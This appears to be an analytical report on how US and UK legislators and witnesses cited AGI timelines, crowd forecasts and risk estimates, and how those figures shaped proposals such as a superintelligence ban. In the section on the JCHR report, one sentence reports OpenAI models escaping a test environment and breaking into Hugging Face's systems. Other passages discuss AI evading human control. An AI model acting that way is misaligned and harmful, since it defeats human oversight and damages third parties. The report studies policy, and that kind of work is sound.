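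Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues invited speakers to the AI Insight Forums of 2023, closed meetings meant to educate members of Congress (Hendrick, 2023, *Addressing the US Senate, UVA Darden Professor Urges Scenario Planning*). The forums were not committee hearings, so the committees' rules on oaths did not apply. Participants sent in statements of up to five pages beforehand (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Outsiders can read these statements but can't see how senators questioned the participants. At the eighth forum alone, which dealt with risk, fifteen participants made statements (Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*).

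Members can also send a witness questions after a hearing. A written answer gives the witness time to look up a source, so it suits precise figures, but the member can't follow up on the spot. Some committees print the answers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence*, the record of one hearing, has an appendix with answers from four witnesses, including about eleven pages from Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND. Mace's committee listed follow-up questions for one witness but noted only that the documents "may be available upon request." A crowd forecast in such an answer could reach a committee without the public noticing.

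A separate federal law punishes knowingly false statements even if they are not made under oath. In Congress, it applies to administrative matters and to investigations and reviews by committees and other congressional bodies, so it could cover a false written answer to a committee. It is less clear whether it would cover a statement to an Insight Forum.

### Dates from inside the companies

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In September 2024 she told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that many scientists and engineers at the leading AI companies thought AGI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three (Toner 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). She based this on her own acquaintance with people in the industry and gave no survey or count of how many held each view.

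The beliefs of the companies' staff support Toner's main argument better than a crowd forecast would. She wanted senators to see that the companies take AGI seriously and still lack good ways to make it safe, and the staff's beliefs are relevant to that whether or not they are right. But she also told the subcommittee that human-level AI within a decade or two was "a real possibility". The staff's views are weaker evidence for that claim, since people who choose to work on AGI probably find it more achievable than other researchers do.

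Toner supported her claims about danger with quotations from people in the AI industry. One was from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who estimated a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization." She used it to illustrate the fear that people will lose control of AI, but Amodei's wording could also cover a war or an engineered pandemic, and it has no time limit. His estimate therefore can't be compared directly with a crowd forecast such as the 1% chance of human extinction within five years of AGI that Metaculus showed in 2026.

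She also wrote that experts "disagree wildly" and that there is no good neutral way to decide between them. Forecasting platforms are an attempt to provide one. Her judgement is fair for AGI but too pessimistic about narrower questions, such as next year's results on a particular test, where platforms can soon check who was right.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the Senate Commerce Committee a more confident date in May 2025. In written testimony quoted by Fox Business in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to testify before Senate committee on AI*, he said he expected AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He recalled that his colleague Greg Brockman had told the committee in 2016 that AGI was "probably between 10 and 100 years away." Brockman's range ran from 2026 to 2116, so AGI arriving in 2028 would fit both forecasts, although they would have supported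 very different policies.

Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. He did not say how many fields or who would judge. A senator could use the Metaculus criteria, whatever their faults, to check in 2029 whether the event had happened, while OpenAI could argue that a wide range of outcomes met Altman's description.

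### The witnesses' own estimates

In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, the economist Anton Korinek (2023) gave the Insight Forum on the workforce three scenarios. In one, AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity, automating some tasks and creating others. In his baseline, AI reaches human-level ability across all work tasks in 20 years (about 2043). In the aggressive scenario, machines can perform all cognitive work within five years, by late 2028. He supported the two faster scenarios with an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expected AI to become smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years.

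Korinek gave each scenario a probability of "at least 10 percent" and described himself as highly uncertain. These minimums add up to only 30%. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, any one of them could have a probability between 10% and 80%, so senators could not tell whether he considered AGI by 2028 improbable or quite likely. His minimum was in line with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which gave a 10% chance of reaching its harder target, high-level machine intelligence, by 2029. Citing the survey would have shown senators that his lower bound was not just one economist's opinion.

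Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make AI safe once it surpasses people. In his *Written statement* (2023) to the forum on risk, he called forecasting technical progress "notoriously difficult" but wrote that developers would likely soon build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. He based this on a "growing number" of AI researchers who expected human-level AI within a decade, perhaps within a few years.

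Bourgon did not cite a survey for the growing number. The 2022 AI Impacts survey would have been awkward for him because its 50% date was 2060. The Metaculus median for the weakly general question was 2028 a year before the forum. That date would have suited him better, but quoting it as a date for human-level AI would have repeated the mismatch in GO-Science's 2023 paper.

Bourgon based his warning about the danger on MIRI's own assessment that researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving it, the most likely outcome is human extinction.

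Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, spoke at the same forum and gave no date or probability. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she compared fears about AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Her main source on expert opinion was a 2020 survey about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. She cited it as evidence that it was unclear which scenarios experts found most plausible, but did not report any of the respondents' estimates.

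The collider comparison is weak evidence because physicists had well-tested theories for assessing the danger. Omaar acknowledged that research on AI safety is still young and that policymakers can't know which group of experts is right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan a response. The first two tasks resemble writing resolution criteria for a forecasting question, so the institute could have given forecasters a better target than the ones they now use.

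### Extrapolating from tests

At the July 2023 Senate hearing, Amodei said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The AI tools then available could fill in some of the steps that require specialist knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI could fill in all the missing steps. He asked for a testing and auditing regime for powerful models, and for restraints to be in place by 2025 or 2026.

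Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. In December 2025, near the middle of that period, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security testified to a House subcommittee. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025) reported that some language models outperformed expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, including practical know-how, but that AI agents were still far from replacing a human colleague on a test of computational biology. She also said that companies train their models to refuse requests about biological weapons, and that no federal law requires them to report their safety evaluations to the government's AI testing centre.

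This evidence shows that Amodei was right about the direction, but it is not enough to tell whether he was right about the risk. He did not say what probability he meant by "substantial", and his oral remarks did not list the missing steps. A forecasting question would have needed both a list and a way to test models against it. Publishing the list might also have helped the people he was worried about, which is a serious obstacle to using public forecasting platforms for this kind of risk.

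At Mace's hearing in September 2025, Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, relied on a different trend, METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can perform doubles every four to seven months. He told members that GPT-5 could handle tasks that take human engineers 2 hours 17 minutes, so agents were two doublings, or roughly 8 to 14 months, from handling a full working day. He did not mention in his opening remarks that METR's figure is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, so members might reasonably have concluded that GPT-5 could be trusted with a two-hour job.

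The prediction was too slow, if anything. GO-Science later reported a length of 12 hours for February 2026, five months after the hearing. Part of the increase came from METR revising its method in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's figure to 214 minutes. Going from 214 minutes to 12 hours is about one and three-quarter doublings, which would have taken seven months at the fast end of Hammond's range.

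Hammond gave less support for his date for human-level AI. He told Mace that he leaned towards 2029, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted in a 1999 book, and that current trends suggested Kurzweil was right. But METR measures mostly software tasks, and Hammond said that robots were many years from outperforming people in every physical domain. He didn't explain how the trend leads to human-level AI by 2029.

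### How members handled the dates

Members rarely had a range or a definition, and they dropped detail when they repeated the numbers. In his opening statement, which he based on the written testimony, Blumenthal gave Amodei's "2 to 3 years" as two years. He attributed the figure to "a number of" the witnesses and added that the time might be shorter.

Mace asked Hammond to define the "singularity", the point at which AI systems build their own successors, and to say how soon it would come. She mentioned Elon Musk's prediction of 2026 and others of "a thousand days or 2,000 days" (June 2028 or March 2031). Hammond called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" but thought it would happen this decade. Representative John McGuire later attributed the 2026 prediction to Hammond and immediately asked another witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, for her date. She expected it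 to take longer and called the idea somewhat hypothetical. The third witness, Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, agreed with her.

McGuire was in effect running a very small expert survey, but without a shared definition and with one answer recorded wrongly. A crowd forecast might not have fared much better. A witness who had said "November 2030, with a one-in-four chance before April 2028" would probably have heard only "2030" repeated. Putting the figures in the written statement, along with the question and the range, would at least give staff an accurate version to consult.

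### Forecasting as a subject in Congress

By 2026, Congress was holding hearings on prediction markets themselves. In May, McHenry (2026) testified before a Senate subcommittee for a coalition that includes the market operator Kalshi (*Testimony of the Honorable Patrick McHenry*). In July, Cylke (2026) testified before a House subcommittee about contracts tied to sports events (*Testimony of the American Gaming Association*). These hearings concerned how the government should regulate the markets and protect their customers, a separate question from whether lawmakers should rely on the prices.

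*Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks*, published by Hammond's organisation, the Foundation for American Innovation, recommends that Congress direct the technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine catastrophic risks from AI. It also recommends that GAO study publications by the AI safety and forecasting community. GAO's examination would be separate from the catastrophic risk assessment that Congress has already required by law. Unlike a member of Congress in a hearing, GAO analysts would have weeks or months to check what a Metaculus question meant.

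In June 2026, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gave the Senate Banking Committee an example of mistaken group predictions. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. Economists and machine learning experts had both predicted that AI would cut the time by slightly under 40%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

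Two groups of specialists agreed almost exactly and were both wrong about the direction. This was only one small experiment with tools from early 2025, and Rinehart used it to show the limits of AI rather than of forecasters. It still illustrates that agreement between groups isn't evidence of accuracy when both rely on the same impressions. He advised Congress to plan for several scenarios and collect better data on how AI changes work.

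### If the date were ten years later

Crowd forecasts would matter most to Congress if a different date would lead to a different decision. Korinek's statement is the clearest case for testing this because he attached probabilities to dates and tied them to specific proposals. He wanted a commission on how AI scenarios would affect workers, and he wanted the Treasury and the health department to produce a plan within twelve months for reforming taxes and benefits. He also proposed a "seed" universal basic income, which would pay everyone a very small amount, mainly to build a payment system that the government could scale up if AI displaced workers.

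Korinek's baseline could move from 2043 to 2053 without weakening his case, as long as the chance of AGI by 2028 stayed at 10%. The nine invented forecasts of group A in the first section, which have a median of 2032, illustrate this. If the five people with the latest dates each add ten years, the median moves to 2042, but three of the nine still expect AGI by 2029. A government that wants to be ready for early arrival therefore has as much reason to prepare as before.

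If every forecast moved ten years later, the aggressive scenario would mean AGI by 2038, and arrival by 2028 would be much less likely. The commission would still be worthwhile because it would cost little, but the twelve-month deadline would be hard to defend. Officials would probably have to rewrite a 2024 plan for taxes and benefits long before 2038. If the payment system took five years to build, Congress could start in 2033 and still finish in time, provided it recognised the signs by then. Korinek's other reason for the seed payment, that the government could use the system in recessions and natural disasters, doesn't depend on AI.

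The same test gives different results for other witnesses.

| Witness | Date behind the argument | Proposal | If everything came ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | 10–20 years, or 1–3 for some insiders | Transparency rules, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Mostly still follows, because the measures also address current AI |
| Amodei | 2–3 years for biological misuse | Testing and auditing by 2025 or 2026 | Testing still follows, the deadline does not |
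| Hammond | This decade, probably 2029 | Government monitoring of frontier AI, chip export controls | Monitoring still follows, export controls depend more on China than on the date |
| Bourgon | Within a decade, perhaps a few years | Licensing, a chip registry, no smarter-than-human AI until it is safe | Still follows if his view of the danger is right |
| Omaar | None | An institute to detect AGI | Unaffected |

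A well-made crowd forecast could have changed Amodei's request more than any other, because he asked Congress to act within about two years and gave the speed of progress as the reason. If forecasters had put the danger in the mid-2030s, Congress could have taken longer to design the tests. If they had agreed with him, senators would have had support for the deadline from people who were not selling AI models.

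A later date for AGI does little to weaken Bourgon's argument, because he thought that solving alignment might take generations and ten more years would probably not be enough. His proposals depend on whether building smarter-than-human AI without solving alignment would be likely to cause extinction. The 1% forecast on Metaculus doesn't answer that, since it covers every way AGI might arrive, including after researchers have solved alignment. Someone who thought extinction 60% likely without a solution, and almost impossible with one, could still enter 1% if they believed that developers would nearly always solve alignment first.

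## Witnesses and members in the UK and other parliaments

On 17 December 2025, two professors from American universities discussed crowd forecasts while giving evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, examines whether British law protects human rights and recommends changes to the government. One professor told members that prediction markets were the best guide to when AI would reach human level. Within minutes, the other described a forecast by superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records, that had turned out badly wrong.

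### Yampolskiy's appeal to prediction markets

Lord Murray of Blidworth asked witnesses to the Joint Committee on Human Rights what impacts they expected from AI over the next ten years and how certain they were. Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville and writes about AI safety, answered first. He called prediction markets "the best tool that we have for predicting the future," according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said they pointed to human-level capability between 2027 and 2030, depending on the definition of AGI, and described that capability as being able to do any useful work expected of an online employee. He added that "probably a 90% chance" within that period was reasonable. He did not name a market or a question.

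Yampolskiy's dates resemble the 2026 Metaculus medians, which were September 2027 for the weakly general question and November 2030 for the general one. If Metaculus was his source, his remark about definitions makes sense, but he was citing a forecasting platform rather than a market. The two dates would also refer to different tests, both less demanding than his online employee, who would have to keep a project going for weeks. He may have had an actual market in mind, but sceptics have little incentive to bet against AGI in a market that runs for years, so a price for 2030 could overstate how likely most informed people think AGI is by then.

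The 90% appears to be Yampolskiy's own estimate, and the Metaculus figures would not support it. The general question's median was November 2030, so forecasters gave only slightly more than a 50% chance that a system would meet the criteria by the end of that year. For the weakly general question the chance was above 75%, but the quartiles alone don't show how far above. The figures in December 2025 may have differed somewhat. A member who heard "prediction markets", "2027 to 2030" and "90%" in one answer could easily have concluded that the markets were 90% certain.

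Lord Murray next asked, "How do you stop it being developed?" Yampolskiy replied that no single measure would be enough. He suggested, among other things, that governments ban the technology where they can and restrict developers to narrow training data, such as DNA data for biology. He said this would only delay the problem, but that the prediction markets were a reason to do it as soon as possible. No member asked which markets he meant or how those markets defined AGI. At the end of the session he asked the committee to recommend a ban on developing "unrestricted general superintelligence" in the UK, and internationally if possible. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best human minds.

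Yampolskiy's request depends less on the dates than his wording suggests. He also told members that no AI company had published even a rigorous blog post on how it would control superintelligence. If he is right, and if uncontrolled superintelligence would be as deadly as he believes, there is a case for a ban whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045. The dates mainly affect how urgent the ban is. If AGI were twenty years away, Parliament could reasonably fund research on control first and decide on a ban later.

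### Mollick's counterexample

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, answered the same question by citing a 2022 forecasting tournament that his colleague Philip Tetlock ran a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while insiders gave 8%. Mollick said that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold in 2025.

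Mollick's citation was much easier to check than Yampolskiy's because it specified the event, the deadline, the forecasters and the numbers. But it was a single example he chose after the result was known. Events that good forecasters rate at 2.3% should still happen about once in 43 times, so a fair test of these forecasters would need their answers to the other questions too.

The superforecasters' miss is still a reason to doubt Yampolskiy's claim about the best tool for predicting the future. However, they expected slower progress than occurred, so their miss is not a reason to think his dates are too early. Different people probably made the forecasts he cited, with three more years of evidence, so the miss is also a poor guide to the accuracy of those forecasts.

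Mollick preferred planning with scenarios to "picking certainties". He thought AI development was unlikely to plateau. He considered a "jagged" general intelligence more likely, with systems very good at some work but not good enough at other work to replace people completely. He said he had no way to measure the risk of a massively destructive superintelligence.

Mollick asked for a fast-moving policy body that would stay close to the newest models, rather than for better forecasts. As an example of what it could watch, he gave GDPval, an OpenAI study in which experts with an average of 14 years' experience set typical tasks from their fields. Other experts did the tasks, which took four to eight hours or more, and a third group compared the results with AI output without knowing which was which. Mollick said that judges preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time when the study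 came out in the summer, and that a model released the week before the hearing scored above 70%. Officials can use results like these to see what AI can do now, but they still have to guess what it will do by the time a law takes effect.

Sir Desmond Swayne asked both witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten, though nobody defined what the ratings meant. Yampolskiy said eleven and Mollick settled on five. Yampolskiy later said their average was around eight.

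### What reached the committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The report's summary and introduction contain no date for AGI and no market figure. A legal summary, Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, lists the main recommendations without a timeline. One is to prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as AGI and superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control.

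This is close to what Yampolskiy had asked for, and arguably goes further, since he had not asked for a ban on AGI as such. His influence is hard to isolate, because the committee held ten oral evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. The reasons lawyers reported from the committee's findings also concern control rather than dates. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, witnesses warned about language models whose behaviour nobody can fully understand or predict, and the committee pointed to a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. By September, members could cite this incident, which is much harder to dispute than a forecast.

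Alex Sobel, by then chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in its press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that AI is so fast-moving and complex that its impact is "hard to accurately predict". The same month he introduced a private member's bill, one that comes from an individual member rather than the government, to ban superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the issue, drafted the bill.

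According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can displace, circumvent or subvert the authorities. Neither Metaculus AGI question would show when such AI was near. A system could pass the robot test by assembling the model Ferrari without posing any threat to the state, and a system that could disable the police's computer networks might fail it.

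Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. The government had two months to reply to the committee's report, and Privacy International notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

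### Dates and probabilities in the House of Lords

Peers discussed superintelligence twice in January 2026. For the committee debate on 8 January, Hansard (2026), the official record, lists a question about keeping advanced AI controllable. The debate on 29 January was about an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Four of the speakers gave some indication of how soon or how likely the danger was, but none cited a forecasting platform or prediction market.

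| Speaker | Estimate | Basis given | Request to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax of Cameron | Superintelligence possibly by 2030; a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity | None for the date; Anthropic's chief executive for the risk | Prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban |
| Baroness Cass | Perhaps less than five years left to act | Her own fear | Legislation |
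| Lord Strasburger | At least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to most researchers; 5–20% in other sources | A 2022 survey; unnamed "reviews of expert reviews" | A moratorium and binding international rules |
| Lord Tarassenko | General AI one level above today's with the next generation of models; no date for superintelligence | His own judgement | A consultation on regulating general AI |

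Lord Fairfax's 10–25% figure is the Dario Amodei estimate that Helen Toner quoted to the US Senate. Amodei gave it as the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but Lord Fairfax cited it as the chance of a narrower outcome, the destruction of humanity.

The survey Lord Strasburger cited was probably the 2022 edition by AI Impacts. His "majority" depends on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across different wordings, so only the highest figure was a majority.

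He didn't need such high numbers for his argument, since he went on to say that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. In 2026, Metaculus showed a 1% chance of human extinction within five years of AGI. That forecast has weaknesses, but it would have met his own standard for action and been harder to dismiss as alarmist.

Lord Tarassenko, who thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, used a five-level scale from Google DeepMind that runs from the ability of an unskilled person to superhuman performance. He placed today's general AI at level 1 and said that "general AGI", meaning level 2, was likely with the next generation of models. He also called the path from level 1 to superintelligence a matter of debate and listed experts who disagreed about it, but another peer could still have quoted him as saying that AGI was imminent.

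Several speakers probably drew on the same material. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the debate on the 29th, thanked it for its support. Baroness Cass said she could leave out some of her quotations because earlier speakers had already used them. A figure that several members repeat may therefore come from a single source.

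Lord Hunt argued for early rules without relying on a predicted date. He recalled Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Jean Innes, then the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, had drawn a different lesson from this history in 2023. She told a Lords committee that 12 years passed between the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978 and the law of 1990, and that "we do not have 12 years" for AI.

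Innes was clearly right about the language models already on sale, but whether she was right about superintelligence depends on the forecast. Twelve years after her evidence is 2035, which is earlier than any of the 50% dates in the expert surveys that GO-Science cited that autumn, but five years later than the 2026 Metaculus median for general AI. Parliament could use forecasts to decide whether it has time for a slow inquiry like Warnock's.

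### Shorter horizons in committee

Innes was speaking at the first hearing of a Lords inquiry into large language models, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). The chair, Baroness Stowell, limited the inquiry to the next three years, and most forecasts at the time put AGI later than that. When Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked what was hype and what was reality, Ian Hogarth, who led the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, said that the computing power available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years and might grow by up to another factor of a million in the next ten.

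The first figure implies a doubling about every four and a half months and the second every six, so Hogarth was allowing for a slowdown. He inferred "breathtaking capabilities" from this growth but did not say what they would be. His most testable prediction was that there would probably be ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. Members could have checked this nine months later, whereas a prediction of AGI by 2040 could take until 2040 to check.

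Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who co-wrote a 2017 review of AI for the government, was more sceptical in April 2026. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), she said there was still time to develop ways to measure AI's safety because the technology was "not moving as quickly as they tell us". By "they" she meant the companies, which she accused of hyping their products. She did not say how much time she thought there was.

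The committee was later renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The opening chapter of its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes frontier AI as advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. This need not contradict Hall, since AI can advance slowly and still outpace regulation.

The committee was less cautious about forecasting the benefits. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's productivity growth over the next decade. It used the top of the range to project up to £38 billion of additional output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The bottom of the range would give only about £12 billion a year.

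Neither the summary nor the opening chapter gives a comparable number for the danger. Yet the first of the ten gaps the committee found in British AI policy is the lack of defined risk thresholds. A rule against releasing a model when the chance of serious harm exceeds some level will work only if somebody estimates that chance. Crowd forecasts could help estimate it for harms that are observable and expected fairly soon, such as a cyberattack above a certain cost.

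### Parliaments outside the UK

Other parliaments have also taken evidence on AI. On 26 January, Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026) resumed a study of the challenges that AI poses. Witnesses there, in Australia or in European parliaments may well have quoted crowd forecasts, and the British examples don't suggest otherwise.

Keyword searches are also a poor way to find such citations. Neither Yampolskiy nor Mollick used the word "Metaculus", and Yampolskiy's "prediction markets" may not have been markets. Witnesses can put a forecast in a footnote to a written submission, or describe it as what "forecasters" expect.

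### How ministers answer

In January 2026 a member asked the technology secretary what steps she was taking to develop safety mechanisms for AGI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in her department, replied in a written answer of 21 January that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI but that the government must take the possibility seriously. He described the work of the AI Security Institute, which studies dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous systems. He also said the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress, but he gave no date or probability.

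This was a fair answer, since the member had not asked for a date. Still, it contains less information than the government had published more than two years earlier, when GO-Science reported that the experts it consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070 to never. Narayan's wording is also compatible with almost any belief, from expecting AGI in 2027 to giving it a 5% chance this century. Ministers may prefer wording this broad because journalists and companies would probably treat any number as official policy.

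Peers asked ministers for timetables more than for forecasts. On 8 January, Baroness Browning asked what timescale the government was working to, and three weeks later Lord Tarassenko asked when it would announce a consultation. Any timetable for a law depends on an assumption about how fast AI will change, so a minister who gives a timetable is also making a rough forecast. To see that assumption, a member could ask in writing which estimates of AI progress the department uses in its planning, where they come from and when it last updated them.

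## The International AI Safety Report and the US catastrophic risk assessment

Governments also commission assessments of AI risk from outside experts. The International AI Safety Report, written by a multinational team, reviews the evidence on the most capable AI systems. The 2026 report used forecasting panels for questions such as test scores and electricity use, but gave no probability that people would lose control of AI. In 2024, RAND assessed AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war and other dangers for the US Department of Homeland Security. It called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" but gave figures for several other hazards.

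### How the international report is made

World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park mandated a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. An interim version came out in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who helped review the UK's discussion paper for the summit, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text.

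More than 30 people write the report. Specialists comment on early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The 32 nominating bodies listed in the 2026 edition include China, the EU and the UN, but not the United States. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers make no policy recommendations, but they decide what to include, so they could have published a probability of catastrophe without any government's approval. However, they would have had to defend it to reviewers from dozens of countries and from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

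In his foreword, Bengio presented forecasts and scenarios as a change made in 2026 to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. His wording suggests that forecasting panels played little part in earlier editions, though those editions may have mentioned surveys or forecasts. The 2026 edition is also narrower. It focuses on risks from the most capable systems and leaves out subjects that the 2025 edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright.

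Bengio and colleagues judged that events since January 2025 had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress outlined in the first edition. They did not mention how likely such progress was according to that edition, so readers can't tell how much this agreement counts in its favour.

### The panel forecasts

The forecasts in the International AI Safety Report are in the 2026 edition's section on capabilities by 2030. Most come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of specialists and superforecasters. The section does not name Metaculus or any prediction market.

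| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Caveat or context in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on "undergraduate-level" problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems | 50% chance of reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | Experts | Experts disagree on whether such gains will extend beyond mathematics and programming |
| Share of US electricity that AI uses by the end of 2030 | 7.4% (median) | Experts | Energy supply will probably not stop the growth in computing power before 2030 |
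| Use of self-driving technology in 2030 | "Limited", no number | Experts | Cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation slow adoption |
| Six years of AI progress (2018–2024) compressed into two | 20% and 8% (medians) | AI forecasting experts and superforecasters, in a pilot study | Evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research is mixed |

These figures are much easier to check than GO-Science's 2023 phrase "much sooner", but they come without the number of forecasters, the spread of their answers or the date they answered. The mathematics forecast also has an unclear target. Bengio and colleagues describe the easiest quarter of FrontierMath as International Mathematical Olympiad level, about half as requiring graduate knowledge, and the rest as research problems. It is hard to tell which of these the experts took to be undergraduate-level, or whether their 55% can be compared with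 the roughly 25% that GPT-5 had scored.

The last question in the table is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because faster progress would leave governments less time to respond. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance three times as fast as it did between 2018 and 2024. The only deadline in the text is "the next few years", which is too vague for an outsider to score the forecasts.

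Forecasters put the chance that the pace of progress would triple at 18% in a world where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This was an increase only for the superforecasters, who had started at 8%. Someone who gives 8% overall and 18% in that world can't consistently put the chance of such systems above about 44% (8 divided by 18), because that case alone would then contribute more than 8%. Group medians need not be consistent in this way, but the arithmetic suggests that the superforecasters doubted both that such systems would arrive soon and that they would triple the pace of progress if they did.

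### Four paths to 2030

For the overall pace of progress, Bengio and colleagues used scenarios instead of panel forecasts. The scenarios came from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues considered all four scenarios plausible and worked out what each would mean for METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

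| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Growth in software task length | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with reliability problems and much human help | Doubles once, then stops | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on clearly defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
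| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month | Doubles every seven months | Moore's law, the steady growth in the computing power of chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | The cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

Measured trends support the faster scenarios. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while the amount needed to reach the same performance has fallen two- to sixfold a year. They think supplies of chips and energy will probably allow this growth to continue until around 2030. In the fastest scenario, AI systems help to improve AI. In the slower scenarios, good training data may run short, investors may lose patience if revenue disappoints, or AI's progress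 in mathematics may not carry over to other work.

Extrapolated trends can be as confusing as forecasts. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that computing power for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. The two figures seem to cover different periods, since fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five. A reader who saw only the first would expect far smaller models in 2030 than one who saw only the second.

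The historical comparisons help readers imagine each path, but one example per path doesn't show how often technologies follow it. Hobbs and colleagues could have estimated a rough base rate for each path by taking a large set of technologies that had improved rapidly for a decade and counting how many stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated over the next five years.

Hobbs and colleagues started from METR's measurement for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, which could complete 137-minute tasks half the time. (Their text also gives 217 minutes, probably a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes.) On their slowest path, in which progress stalls, this task length would double once, to about four and a half hours, and stay there until 2030. But GO-Science reported a length of 12 hours for February 2026, the month in which the OECD paper came out. A single doubling from METR's revised GPT-5 figure of 214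 minutes would still give only about seven hours. The accelerating path would also have reached only about seven hours by February 2026.

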